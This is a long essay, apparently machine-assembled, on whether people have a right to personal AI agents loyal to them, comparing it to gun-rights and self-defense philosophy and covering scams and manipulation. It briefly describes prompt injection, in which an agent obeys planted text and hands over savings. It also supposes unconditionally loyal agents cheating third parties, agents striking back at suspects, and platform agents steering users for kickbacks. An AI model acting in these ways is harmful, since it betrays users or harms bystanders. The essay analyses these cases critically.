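# Self-defense arguments for personal AI agents loyal to their users

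## What the self-defense argument for personal AI agents says

A personal AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts for one person, for example by reading mail, answering calls, buying things or negotiating a bill. Some writers argue that people need such agents to protect them from scams, manipulation, surveillance and hostile AI, and that the agents must be loyal to their users. A few compare this need to the right to keep a weapon for self-defense. The argument is recent, and its proponents do not all share the same goals. Parts of it appear in a podcast interview, a gun-rights newsletter, the pages of a consumer-research project and a long essay by an independent writer.

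### Agents and their principals

An AI agent can carry out tasks as well as answer questions like a chatbot. The law-journal article *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025) describes an agent as something that can make decisions and take actions on behalf of someone else. The person or organization it acts for is called the principal. When a family sells its house, for example, the family is the principal and the estate agent is the agent. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* lists booking travel, shopping and managing online accounts among the tasks that AI agents are starting to take on, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* adds switching services, negotiating and troubleshooting.

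An agent doesn't always act for the person talking to it. A customer who types a complaint into a bank's chat window is dealing with the bank's agent, and most customers know it. It is harder to tell whom an assistant serves when someone installs it for their own use but a company built it, hosts it and earns money from it. If a traveler asks such an assistant for a hotel, it might put one hotel first because that hotel pays the assistant's maker a commission on each booking. The traveler would see the recommendation without knowing about the commission. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* also uses travel and shopping as its example, and says an agent that is loyal by design would resist hidden kickbacks. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* says the alternative is that agents turn into "sophisticated sales funnels".

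User loyalty is an agent's disposition to act for its user and for no competing party, such as its maker, an advertiser or a platform. The term describes how the agent behaves when interests diverge and implies nothing about feelings. A platform agent is one that a platform company controls and designs to act in the company's own interests. User loyalty can be unconditional or conditional. An unconditionally loyal agent is not limited by the law or the interests of others, so it would help its user cheat a neighbor. A conditionally loyal agent stops at limits that protect other people or uphold the law. A third party, such as the neighbor, is someone affected by what the agent does who is neither its user nor its maker.

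Most agents on sale serve both the user and the company to some degree. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, reports that commercial AI providers generally do not agree in their consumer terms to act as fiduciaries, who must by law put another person's interests ahead of their own, as a trustee does. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *AIs Are Not Jobs-ian Bicycles of the Mind* doubts that users can tell whether they, the agent, the company that deployed it, or some mix of these is in control.

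### Writers who invoke arms

George Hotz, a programmer who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, made the comparison with guns in a 2023 interview, printed in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*. Fridman had worried that language models would make it easier for people with bad intentions to hire a killer or build a bomb. Hotz answered that if the trouble is that machines give intelligence to people who lack it, then by that reasoning intelligence should be controlled and given only to good people. He found that idea horrifying and would give intelligence to everybody. He said he "kind of" subscribes to the saying that the best defense against a bad guy with a gun is a good guy with a gun, and "really" subscribes to it for intelligence.

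Hotz respects the view that nobody should have powerful AI, just as he respects the view that nobody should have guns, but he rejects a rule that only trusted authorities may have powerful AI. "I'm worried about alignment between me and AI company," he told Fridman. Alignment means the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. Researchers mostly use the word for a company and its AI system, while Hotz applied it to the company and its customer.

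The interview also describes how the defense would work, which is rare in this literature. In Hotz's example, an intelligence agency sends a thousand bots onto Twitter to persuade him of something, and a powerful AI on his own computer recognizes each message as a psychological operation and filters it out. He compares this to an ad blocker. When Fridman pointed out that a small trusted group already controls nuclear weapons, Hotz replied that a nuclear weapon is no defense against another nuclear weapon, while one AI can filter out what another produces. If he is right, distributing AI widely would protect people in a way that distributing warheads widely would not.

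Open Source Defense, a gun-rights group with a newsletter and an investment arm, made the constitutional version of the claim in July 2026. It was responding to a 20-day period in which the public had no open access to Fable, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The group's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* accepts that AI is dangerous but denies that it should therefore be regulated. People usually defend technological freedom with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech, because it offers a ready legal argument for being left alone by the government. Open Source Defense argues that as technology grows more dangerous, "the Second Amendment is the better fit", because the right to bear arms already rests on the idea that dangerous technology should be decentralized and that its good effects will counteract the bad ones. The group wants the rights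 to create, sell, buy and possess AI treated in the same way.

Katherine Boyle of the venture-capital firm a16z makes a related but broader argument in *The Right to Bear Technology* (2025). She notes that the Second Amendment is the only one of the 27 amendments to name a specific piece of technology, and she traces an American belief in a right to use technology freely, for expression, leverage and, if necessary, force, back to it. She concedes that the Constitution does not codify this broader right. Her essay is about national strength and the history of Silicon Valley, and it does not discuss AI agents. Boyle's firm and Open Source Defense both invest in technology companies, which is a reason to read them as advocates but not to think they are wrong.

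Neither text discusses scams or loyalty. Open Source Defense argues for a right to possess AI, and it treats the state as the adversary. Possession is nearly enough with a gun, because the maker of a rifle cannot control it after the sale. But the maker of a hosted AI model can retrain it, restrict it or fill it with advertising while the customer goes on paying, so a right to buy AI could be fully honored and still leave everyone with platform agents. Hotz's remark about the AI company shows that he saw this problem. The analogy with guns does not show that a right to have AI includes a right to AI that answers to its user, so that step needs a separate argument.

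### Writers who argue only from protection

Alex Pentland, a computational social scientist at MIT and Stanford, approaches the argument through consumer protection. In *Why AI Keeps Failing Society*, a December 2025 episode of the SuperDataScience Podcast, he described a project with Consumer Reports to build agents that work for their users personally, and framed its question as whether an agent serves Amazon or the user. He also said that when Washington, D.C., held a public consultation on how the city should use AI, residents surprised the organizers by saying they "wanted AI to defend them against city".

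Although Pentland's account uses the word "defend", the personal AI he went on to describe would deal with regulations, find opportunities and fill out forms. A month earlier, in Stanford HAI's *Sandy Pentland* (2025), he had described the residents' wishes without mentioning defense. They wanted agents to help with the complexities of government, tell them when things were ready and make sure they were not making mistakes. People do need this help, especially those with two jobs and three children. But needing help with a confusing form is different from needing protection against an attack, so the consultation is weak evidence that people want an AI for self-defense in Hotz's sense.

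Pentland comes closer to that sense when he talks about fraud. Large retailers know much more about their customers than their customers know about them. People who pool what they have learned about scams and good deals can bargain on more equal terms, much as American farmers once founded their own banks when the eastern ones charged them too much. In a talk the same autumn, reported in Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025), he called the loyal agent "something that you own", which uses its owner's data without sharing it. He thinks it should have a legal duty to act in its owner's best interest, like a doctor's toward a patient, and that existing law already provides one. He would judge the project partly by whether people avoid scams.

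His version of loyalty is conditional. In the podcast he complained that today's agents sometimes do illegal things and need real guardrails, and he wanted agents that carry out the user's intent lawfully. He also said that AI should advise people but not make decisions for them, "at least not in the next several years", because it was not reliable enough. Under that limit, an agent could warn its user that a caller is probably a fraud, but it could not decide to end the call.

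In *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2026), Gwern Branwen illustrates the case for a protective agent with a story about his great-aunt. The year before, he had tried to phone her to ask whether he could leave his car in her driveway during a long trip, but her voicemail was full every time. Shortly before the trip he called her daughter, who explained that the voicemail was full on purpose. There were too many phone scams, so the great-aunt no longer trusted herself to handle her own calls and screened everything through her daughter. Gwern then asked himself why he expected to do any better in a few years, given that he already had trouble spotting AI-written text and ignored more and more of his email.

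He does not expect commercial chatbots to help, because he considers them "deeply misaligned with you, and aligned with their owners", who have every incentive to sell advertising and subscriptions. He proposes a model trained to emulate one user's values and preferences, which he calls a guardian angel. Among other things, it would screen all incoming messages for attacks. He says such models would be one layer in a society's defenses and would not solve the larger problem of aligning AI. He does not invoke arms in his argument. He has also founded a startup to build guardian angels.

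The story of the great-aunt supports more of Gwern's argument than he uses it for, but it also raises difficulties for him. She already had a loyal agent, her daughter, and the arrangement protected her because the daughter had her interests at heart. An answering service paid by telemarketers would have left her worse off than no screening at all. But this protection came from a relative and involved no AI, so the story leaves open how many people could be protected in similarly ordinary ways. And the first person the story mentions being kept out was an honest great-nephew with a question about a driveway. Any agent that filters calls will block some honest callers too, which is bad for them and for its user.

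Some legal scholars argue for user-controlled agents on wider grounds. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* proposes trusted personal agents that would question and contest the consequential decisions of "Institutional AIs", the systems organizations use to judge the people they deal with. In *Consumer Agents*, Van Loo (2026) argues that the technology for a good shopping assistant, or for a browser plug-in that filters out toxic posts, has long existed, but businesses have stifled it with lawsuits and technical barriers. He writes that Amazon and other companies are now successfully using the same tactics against consumers who shop with ChatGPT and other AI agents.

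### The argument in seven premises

None of these authors states the whole argument. The reconstruction below arranges their claims so that they would support a conclusion if all of them were true.

1. People may defend themselves against wrongful attack.
2. The right to defend oneself gives people a right to effective means of defense.
3. Scams, manipulation, surveillance and hostile AI are wrongful attacks of the kind that justifies defense.
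4. A personal AI agent is an effective means of defense against them.
5. Only an agent loyal to its user will do.
6. Other protection, from states, banks, platforms and AI companies, does not suffice.
7. People can hold this means of defense without unacceptable danger to others.

The conclusion is that people have a right to personal AI agents that are loyal to them.

Premises 1 and 2 are moral claims. Almost everyone accepts the first. The second is more contested because it derives the right to a tool from another right, and philosophers who agree about self-defense disagree about whether it extends to owning a gun. Premise 4 is empirical, and one could test it by giving agents to some people and comparing their fraud losses with those of people without agents. Premise 5 is also largely empirical. It would be false if an agent run by a bank or phone company, which has its own reasons to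 stop fraud, protected customers just as well as an agent that answered only to them.

The other three premises mix factual and moral questions. Evidence can show how much money people lose to scams or how often an advertiser manages to steer them, but whether a manipulative advertisement is a wrongful attack is a moral question. Hotz would have his AI treat psychological operations and ordinary advertisements alike, which is convenient for a filter but too hasty for a moral argument. Premise 6 depends on evidence about what banks and governments achieve and a standard for what counts as enough. Premise 7 depends on a forecast of the harm that widely held agents would do and a judgment about how much harm other people must tolerate.

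Open Source Defense focuses on premises 2 and 7 and says little about premises 3 to 6. Pentland and Gwern focus on 4 and 5, with some attention to 3. They don't have to defend 7 at length, since a program that screens mail or compares prices does not look like a weapon. Leaving arms out of the argument gives them this advantage, but perhaps only temporarily. Gwern's guardian angel would also direct many other agents on its user's behalf, and a system able to do that for an honest user could also do it for a swindler.

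Hotz comes closest to holding all the premises. He describes an attack and a defense against it, distrusts the company in the middle and the authorities above it, and supports premise 7 by arguing that good people outnumber bad ones. He reasons that if only a few people have AI, they may turn out to be the bad ones, but giving it to everybody will certainly put more of it in good hands. But having more good people is enough only if each person can do about as much harm as another can prevent. Fridman objected that one man with a thousand bots could manipulate millions. Hotz replied that intelligence agencies already do this, and that a lone hacker like himself lacks the endurance to deploy his exploits steadily over five years. An agent that runs day and night would seem to supply that endurance. Gwern, who argues for the same kind of protection, remarks that it takes only one person in the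 world to launch a bot that is trying to destroy you. If so, a majority of good people is not enough, and premise 7 depends on whether their defenses work better than the attacks.

Hotz also reads premise 3 more narrowly than the list does, taking hostile AI to mean only AI that humans use against other humans. He dismissed the idea of a machine that turns on people by itself as "sci-fi B movie garbage." A reader who also fears AI systems that act without anyone's instruction has more reason to want protection, but also more reason to worry about premise 5, because the protecting agent is an AI system too and might itself go wrong.

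If one premise fails, the others may still support a weaker conclusion. Without premise 5, people might still have a right to effective protection, but a bank could provide it. Without premise 6, a personal agent is one good option among several, and nobody can claim it as a matter of self-defense. If premise 7 holds for agents that filter and warn but not for agents that can strike back, the right covers only those that filter and warn. Premise 7 also limits how much loyalty the argument can justify. An agent that would do anything for its user is more dangerous to others than one that keeps to the law, so unconditional loyalty needs a much stronger version of the premise than the conditional loyalty Pentland has in mind.

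The conclusion is also ambiguous about whom the right is held against. The Second Amendment restrains governments, so it would help a citizen whom the state forbade to run a model at home, but not Van Loo's shoppers, whose agents a retailer is shutting out. Pentland's duty of loyalty would bind whoever supplies the agent. Even if nobody interferes with the right, few people may be able to use it. Gwern thinks a guardian angel should be designed, as of mid-2026, to cost more than $1,000 a month. His great-aunt would be free to buy one, but self-defense arguments have rarely been used to claim that anyone would owe her one.

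## Self-defense and the right to its means

The permission in premise 1, to defend oneself against wrongful attack, is conditional. The right to effective means in premise 2 is supposed to follow from it, but a permission to fight off an attacker does not obviously include a right to own anything. Philosophers have mostly debated this step using handguns as the example, and some of their arguments apply to software better than others.

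### The conditions of self-defense

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrates the standard conditions for self-defense with invented cases. The threat must be wrongful. If a man tries to kill a rival out of jealousy, the rival may use force on him, and the jealous man can't justify hitting back as self-defense. The force must also be necessary. If breaking the attacker's arm would stop him, killing him is wrong. It must be proportionate too. If Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can prevent it only by killing her with a flamethrower, Victoria must take the slap. The person who suffers the force must also be liable to it, which means having no right against it in the circumstances. If Victor stops an attacker with a grenade that also injures a bystander, only the attacker is liable. Victor may injure the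 bystander only if the good he achieves is much greater than the harm.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable. Some require blame, others require only responsibility for a risky choice, and Judith Jarvis Thomson held that being about to violate someone's right is enough. The disagreement matters most when someone acts on a mistake. Suppose a homeowner hears on the news that a murderer has escaped, and the murderer's innocent twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell. She aims a shotgun at him. Nobody could blame her, given her evidence, but he has done nothing to lose his right not to be shot. An agent that takes an honest caller for a swindler makes a similar mistake but does much less harm. For example, Gwern lost only a phone call when he was trying to ask his great-aunt about her driveway.

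The conditions restrict harm to other people, and most of what a protective agent would do harms nobody. A woman who hangs up on a swindler doesn't have to show that hanging up was necessary or proportionate, because the swindler never had a right to be heard. The conditions apply when an agent acts against the person at the other end. Swindlers sometimes send their messages from a stranger's hijacked account. The stranger then resembles a man in another of the encyclopedia's cases, whose phone a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher who writes on war and self-defense, thinks this man is not liable, since he had no reason to suspect that making a call would hurt anyone. An agent that filters out the stranger's messages does her no wrong, but one that wiped her computer would harm someone who was not liable.

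So premise 1 is easy to satisfy for agents that only filter and warn, perhaps so easy that a right of self-defense seems to add nothing, just as nobody needs a special right to ignore a phone call. The right matters when somebody else interferes with the means of defense, and Michael Huemer's argument for gun ownership is based on that kind of interference.

### Huemer's argument

Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, starts from a presumption of liberty, under which people may do as they like unless there is a positive reason to deny them the right, such as harm or excessive risk to others. He finds no such reason against owning a gun. He argues that a gun makes it easier to do wrong, but that doing wrong still takes a separate decision. He also notes that the average American is nineteen times more likely to die from an accidental fall than from a gun accident. The resulting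 right is prima facie, meaning that it always carries some weight but can be overridden by strong enough reasons.

A derivative right gets at least some of its weight from another right that it serves. Huemer thinks the right to own a gun is largely derivative. In his view, it has some weight of its own, because shooting is a way of life for many people, but it matters most as a means of self-defense. The right of self-defense in turn serves other rights, including the right to life.

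Huemer uses a story to show how serious it is to prevent someone from defending himself. A killer breaks into a house where two people are staying. One of them, for some reason, holds the other down while the killer stabs him. Huemer calls this person the accomplice, though he may never have met the killer. Holding someone down for a few moments is ordinarily a minor wrong, but most people would consider this act close to murder. Huemer explains that the accomplice stopped the victim from defending himself or fleeing. He concludes that preventing someone from preventing a death is about as serious as killing.

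In the next version, the victim keeps a gun by the bed. When the victim reaches for it, the accomplice grabs it and runs away, and the killer stabs the victim to death. What the accomplice does seems about as wrong as before. Huemer argues that a state that confiscates guns is in the accomplice's position, because it can predict that some of the people it disarms will die or suffer serious injury as a result. Not knowing which people these will be does not excuse the state. If someone ties up a family of five where wolves roam, expecting the wolves to eat one or two of them, he is no less guilty because he doesn't know which ones.

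The last step concerns what could override the right. Most people think a judge may not convict an innocent man to prevent riots that would kill several others. Huemer reasons that if disarming a victim is comparable to murder, then a state may not ban guns unless the ban would prevent many times as many deaths as it caused.

In 2003 he also argued that guns do more good than harm, citing fifteen surveys whose average estimate was 1.8 million defensive gun uses a year in the United States. Huemer (2019), in *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, more cautiously says that an unbiased review would find the evidence inconclusive on most of the questions studied. He thinks a ban is still unjustified, because harms and benefits of roughly similar size fall far short of the "many times" threshold. His argument therefore depends almost entirely on the comparison with the accomplice.

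### Switching off a scam filter

Suppose a retired man has an agent that listens to his calls and interrupts when it detects signs of fraud. A swindler calls, posing as his bank. The man's lodger switches the agent off during the call, and the man transfers his savings. Pressing a button on someone else's phone is usually a trivial wrong, like holding someone down for a moment. The lodger's act was much worse because, as in Huemer's explanation, it took away the man's protection when he needed it.

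The man loses his money but keeps his life, so the stakes are lower and the lodger resembles an accomplice to theft. *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All* (Crummett and Swenson, 2019) quotes Huemer as holding that violating a derivative right is serious in proportion to the importance of the right it serves. On that principle, a right to a scam filter should also be easier to override than a right to a gun. In an emergency, a state may take someone's property for reasons that would never justify killing the owner. Anyone who applies Huemer's argument to fraud therefore has to give up most of his "many times" margin, except perhaps where fraud ruins people.

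Unlike a killer with a knife, a swindler needs his victim's cooperation. The man could have hung up even with the filter off, so the lodger may have removed only one of his defenses. Huemer considers an accomplice who takes away only the victim's most effective means of defense, and judges him less guilty than the original accomplice but still very guilty. The lodger may be closer to the original accomplice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an escape plausibly counts as available only if the victim has evidence of it, so a hidden trapdoor does not make force unnecessary. Similarly, a man who believes he is talking to his bank has no evidence that he should hang up. The warning was most of his defense, since the fraud depended on his not knowing that he needed to protect himself.

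It also matters who switches the filter off. In Huemer's story, the gun is already in the victim's room and the accomplice seizes it. A lodger who switches off a filter running on the man's own computer does the same. A company that runs the filter on its servers and ends the service has stopped helping him. Huemer (2016) himself says in *Gun Rights and Noncompliance* that actively stopping people from protecting themselves is much worse than failing to protect them. Gun-rights advocates typically make the same distinction, claiming a right not to be deprived of a gun but no right to be given one, as McMahan points out in *A Challenge to Gun Rights*. The company may have broken a contract, and ending the service in secret would be worse than ending it with a month's notice. But the accomplice case gives much more support to someone who runs her own agent than to a customer of a hosted one.

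One might explain the lodger's wrong without a right of self-defense. Cetty (2024), in *Self-defense, claim-rights, and guns*, takes this approach to guns. Defenders of gun rights say that only such a right can explain why interference is wrong, and he proposes an explanation that doesn't rely on it. The lodger's case seems to have simpler explanations. He tampered with a phone that wasn't his, and if he knew who was calling, he helped a thief. Huemer would answer that helping the crime and blocking the defense are the same wrong described in two ways. The simpler explanations are enough to condemn the lodger, but they don't show that a legislature would wrong anyone by openly banning such filters. That conclusion requires premise 2 to be true in something like Huemer's sense.

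### A right to the most effective means

Some gun-rights advocates hold that the right of self-defense includes a right not to be deprived of the most effective means of exercising it. McMahan tests this principle on prisoners, who live in constant danger of assault and whose guards cannot always be present. The state still denies them guns, and few people think this violates their rights. McMahan doesn't accept that prisoners have forfeited the right of self-defense, because it would still seem wrong to take a gun from a convict who needed it to stop a murderer. He concludes that self-defense serves a more basic right to physical security. A rule that disarms people respects that right if it leaves each of them safer.

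Dixon (2011), in *Handguns, Philosophers, and the Right to Self-Defense*, similarly argues that if a handgun ban makes each person less likely to be murdered, it neither violates the right to self-defense nor sacrifices anyone for the common good. David DeGrazia also criticizes permissive gun laws but does not want a total ban. According to *Against Moderate Gun Control* (Hsiao and Bernstein 2016), which opposes his view, he thinks a moral right to handguns depends on two assumptions: that handguns are necessary and effective for self-defense in the United States today, and that nothing overrides the right. He doubts that the argument for this right succeeds. On his reading of the evidence, people in households with guns face, on average, a higher chance of violent death than those in households without them. He would allow handguns only to people who show a special need and pass a rigorous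 safety course.

Hsiao and Bernstein defend gun rights by claiming a right to a reasonable means of self-defense, not necessarily the best one. They reply to DeGrazia that the average effect of owning a gun does not settle whether a particular household is better off armed. They would require the licensing authority to show why an applicant should not have a gun. They also accuse DeGrazia of ignoring studies that found no link between guns and homicide or suicide.

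Huemer replies to Dixon and McMahan that a gun ban would not make everyone safer. He describes a woman whose estranged husband has beaten her and threatened to kill her. She needs a gun whether or not he has one, because he is much heavier and stronger. She also cannot count on the police. In 1972 Ruth Bunnell told the San Jose police that her husband was on his way to murder her. They told her to call back when he arrived, but he stabbed her to death as soon as he got there. The city argued that it had owed her no duty of protection, and a court dismissed the suit against it. Crummett and Swenson reject Huemer's conclusion but concede that he is right about the woman with the violent husband.

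The objection to a right to the most effective means of self-defense is weaker when the means is a program that filters and advises. A gun in a prisoner's cell endangers other prisoners, but a device that warned him of an approaching attacker would endanger nobody, and confiscating it would be hard to justify. Public Discourse (2018) defines a reasonable means of self-defense as one that can deliver a proportionate amount of force. That definition was made for guns and would exclude filters altogether. If self-defense matters because it keeps people safe, a means that works without force should qualify at least as easily.

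Software makes the objection stronger in one respect. The police refused to help Bunnell when she asked, and once her husband arrived she had no chance to call them again, whereas the target of a fraud can often call the bank back, ask a daughter or wait a day. Someone with those options may already have reasonable means of defense, even if an agent would be better. A right to reasonable means supports a claim to some protection that works, but to a personal agent in particular only if ordinary precautions fail, as they do when a fraud is so convincing that the target doesn't think to take them.

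DeGrazia's worry that a weapon may endanger its owner applies to agents too. An agent that reads mail can mistake text planted in a message for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection, and hand over the user's savings. Only evidence about agents can show how often this happens. If it happens often, an agent is a poor means of defense and premise 2 gives nobody a claim to it. But unlike a gun in the house, which also puts the rest of the family at risk, an agent that fails this way mostly hurts the person who chose to rely on it, and adults may usually take such risks with their own money.

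### Weighing everyone's safety

Crummett and Swenson accept that a gun ban would make some people less safe, but they still think Huemer's argument probably fails, because the government doesn't know who those people are. They adapt an argument by the philosopher Caspar Hare about a runaway trolley. Five suitcases are on the track and one is on a footbridge above it, and a person is locked in one of the six. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would stop the trolley. An onlooker who pushes it has a five-in-six chance of saving the person and a one-in-six chance of killing them. The onlooker ought to push, for the same reason that a surgeon ought to perform a dangerous operation if it gives the patient the best chance.

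In a larger version of the case, there are six such tracks with one person at each. Five of the people are on the tracks and one is on a footbridge, but the onlooker cannot tell which. He ought to push at each track, so he ought to push at all six, although he will then kill one person and save five. Many people would refuse to push a man off a bridge to save five others if they could see that he was on it. Crummett and Swenson think the onlooker's ignorance makes the difference, because pushing gives each of the six the best chance on the evidence he has. They conclude that an action that maximizes everyone's expected safety does not generally violate anyone's right to physical security. In their view, if a gun law makes people safer on average and the government cannot identify those it endangers, the number of lives it saves doesn't have to be many times the number lost because of it.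 Like DeGrazia, they would make exceptions for people who can show a special need.

They consider the objection that taking away a person's gun doesn't make that person safer, since the benefit comes from disarming other people. They imagine Abby, who is about to receive a shotgun although most of her attackers are far away, and Bob, who is about to receive a sniper rifle although his attackers are close. Each has a 25 percent chance of survival. Swapping the guns would raise both chances to 75 percent. If Abby had both guns, her chance would be 90 percent, but Bob's would fall to 5 percent. Swapping seems clearly right, even though taking away Abby's shotgun, considered alone, makes her less safe. They argue that a course of action should be judged as a whole, by whether it makes each person as safe as possible without unfairly favoring someone.

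In his 2019 article, Huemer answers what he calls the Ignorance Defense, an argument similar to Crummett and Swenson's, though he does not mention them. In his example, a sheriff can prevent riots by fabricating evidence against the owner of a car with a certain license plate, but doesn't know who the owner is. Given what the sheriff knows, each villager is safer if he goes ahead, yet framing an unknown innocent seems as wrong as framing a known one. Huemer also asks what would count as knowing the victim, and whether a first name or a blurry photograph would be enough.

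The sheriff's case is a good objection to the view that ignorance alone can make a harm permissible. Crummett and Swenson can avoid it because they allow that people can object to some treatment for reasons other than safety. They suggest, for instance, that someone might have more reason to avoid dying in a state-run medical experiment than to avoid dying of a disease. People plausibly have a similar reason to object to being framed by the sheriff. It is less plausible that they have one to object to being refused a handgun, and Huemer would have to show that they do.

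Crummett and Swenson's argument has little force against software that only filters and advises. It depends on other people becoming safer when someone loses the means of defense, and taking away scam filters would help only swindlers. Swindlers blocked from one phone may try another, but that is a reason to give more people filters. A company that hosts an agent is also less able to plead ignorance than a government is. In their example, the government knows little about Bob Smith of Millersburg, Missouri, beyond such facts as his age and income. The company may have processed his mail for years and could have a good idea of what would happen to him without protection.

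The argument becomes much stronger if the same software can also write scams. A lawmaker who restricts a general-purpose model to keep it from swindlers also takes a possible scam filter away from honest people, and cannot know in advance which of them will lose their savings without it. Crummett and Swenson's government is in nearly the same position. For such a model, premise 2 is not enough without premise 7, the claim that people can hold this means of defense without unacceptable danger to others.

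Cetty's *Private Guns and Public Safety* (Blog of the APA, 2025) offers another challenge to Huemer's "many times" requirement. Cetty argues that a handgun protects its owner only while the state keeps threats fairly rare, predictable and mild. If widespread gun ownership weakens the state's ability to keep the peace, as McMahan's warning about an arms race suggests it could, it also weakens the self-defense that gun owners care about. Defenders of strict gun laws would then only have to show that easy access to guns threatens public safety. This argument hardly applies to software that screens calls, since screened phones don't make it harder for the police to keep order. It could apply to agents that struck back at suspected attackers.

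### Moral rights and constitutional rights

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to keep a gun and use it for lawful purposes such as self-defense at home, whether or not the owner serves in a militia. The Court struck down Washington, D.C.'s handgun ban, along with a rule that guns at home be kept inoperable. But it said that governments may still bar felons from having guns and keep guns out of places such as schools, and that the right covers weapons in common use rather than dangerous and unusual ones.

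Open Source Defense wants the right to possess AI treated like the right to bear arms, so it has to show that AI is enough like a weapon to deserve that treatment. The moral argument for personal agents doesn't require this, because it depends on whether the agent protects people and how much it harms others. A court's decision about whether a scam filter is an arm doesn't change how useful the filter is.

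A person can have either the moral right or the constitutional right without the other. If DeGrazia is right about the dangers of guns at home, many Americans have a constitutional right to a handgun but no moral right to one. The Second Amendment doesn't protect a pensioner in Leeds, but a lodger who switched off his filter would wrong him as much as if he were American. The moral right also holds against private people, such as the accomplice in Huemer's story, while the Second Amendment restrains only governments.

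There may be a simpler moral argument, at least for filters. A reply to McMahan on Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2015) argues that gun rights need no basis in self-defense, because there is a strong presumption against banning things that are not intrinsically wrong. Many people will find this unconvincing for guns, which kill bystanders, but it is much more persuasive for a program that sorts its user's own mail. However, this argument gives the user only a claim to be left alone, which a lawmaker could override more easily than a claim to protection from serious harm.

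Calling AI a weapon could leave some users worse off. *Heller* allows governments to bar felons from having guns, and a legislature that classed personal agents as arms might try to bar felons from having those too. But felons can also be swindled, and a criminal record is no reason to take away someone's scam filter.

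## Attack: when scams, manipulation, surveillance and hostile AI justify defense

Premise 3 is that scams, manipulation, surveillance and hostile AI are wrongful attacks of the kind that justifies defense. Agents that only filter and warn don't need an attack to justify them, but people have a stronger claim to these agents, and taking them away is a worse wrong, if they keep out attacks. Huemer's accomplice does something close to murder only because the man he helps is a murderer. Similarly, the lodger who switched off the scam filter helped a thief. If the filter had blocked only honest advertisements, his act would mostly have been an annoyance.

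An attack here means conduct that violates someone's rights or is about to. Much harmful conduct is not an attack. If a baker ruins a competitor by opening a shop across the street, she has not attacked him, so he may not block her door in self-defense.

### Scams

A scam uses deliberate deception to get money or information from someone. In a typical phishing call, the caller poses as the target's bank, asks her to read out a code that has just arrived on her phone, and uses it to empty her account. This is an attack even though she gave him the code herself, because she thought she was helping her bank and never agreed to pay a stranger. Poisoning is likewise an attack even though the victim picks up the glass. The caller knows what he is doing and has no excuse, so he is liable whether liability requires blame, responsibility or only a threat to someone's rights.

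The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Fraud made up about 453,000 of the complaints and more than $17.7 billion of the losses. Americans over 60 reported losing about $7.7 billion, 37 percent more than the year before. The true losses are probably higher, because these totals include only what people chose to report.

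Not all of these losses are relevant to personal agents. IC3 lists investment fraud as the costliest crime of 2025, at $8.6 billion, followed by business email compromise, at $3 billion, in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to pay him. The company needs protection from this fraud, and an employee's personal agent may never see the message. Fake technical support cost people $2.1 billion, romance and similar confidence schemes $929 million, and impersonation of government officials about $798 million.

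Investment and romance frauds also fit the idea of an attack less neatly than the phishing call does. They often begin with weeks of friendly conversation with no mention of money. The swindler is clearly acting wrongly from his first message, since he is already deceiving his target, but the attack is hard to recognize because that message may look exactly like one from a lonely stranger.

The FBI's 2025 figures also include, for the first time, a count of complaints that mention AI. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* reports 22,364 such complaints with losses of more than $893 million, about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of all losses. The FBI's examples, listed in KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), include fake social profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and videos that imitate public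 figures or relatives.

iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. A victim who never realizes that the voice on the phone was synthetic won't mention AI in the complaint. The average loss in the AI complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. But $632 million of the $893 million lost came from investment schemes, which tend to cause large losses even without AI, so the difference doesn't show that AI increases the loss from a given fraud.

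The share of fraud that uses AI makes little difference to premise 3, because forging a letter wrongs the target as much as faking a voice does. It matters more to whether people need an agent rather than some other defense. If most fraud still works without AI, familiar precautions such as calling the bank back might stop some of it.

### Manipulation

People use "manipulation" for anything from blackmail to flattery. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her. It bypasses her judgment because she never gets to weigh it.

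Persuasion, in their sense, offers someone reasons she can evaluate. Coercion openly leaves her only one reasonable option, and she usually knows who is to blame. They treat deception as one kind of manipulation, as when a person who wants the house cleaned falsely tells their partner that the partner's mother is coming to visit. Scams are therefore also manipulation, though much manipulation involves no lie. Nudges, which change how choices are presented, may or may not be manipulative. A nutrition label isn't, but a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level plausibly is, since it influences diners without their noticing.

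Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. Some define it as any influence that gets around a person's reason, which would include an open attempt to make someone feel guilty. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, holds that manipulation is only sometimes hidden but always careless.

The disagreement affects how to classify an advertisement aimed at an inferred weakness. Suppose a lender infers from a man's browsing that he is about to miss a rent payment, and shows him an advertisement for an expensive loan late that night. He doesn't know why it has appeared now, and the lender is counting on his panic. This is manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition because the influence is hidden. If an honest label explained why he was seeing the advertisement, they would probably not call it manipulation. Someone who defines manipulation as bypassing reason could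 still object that the lender was exploiting his panic.

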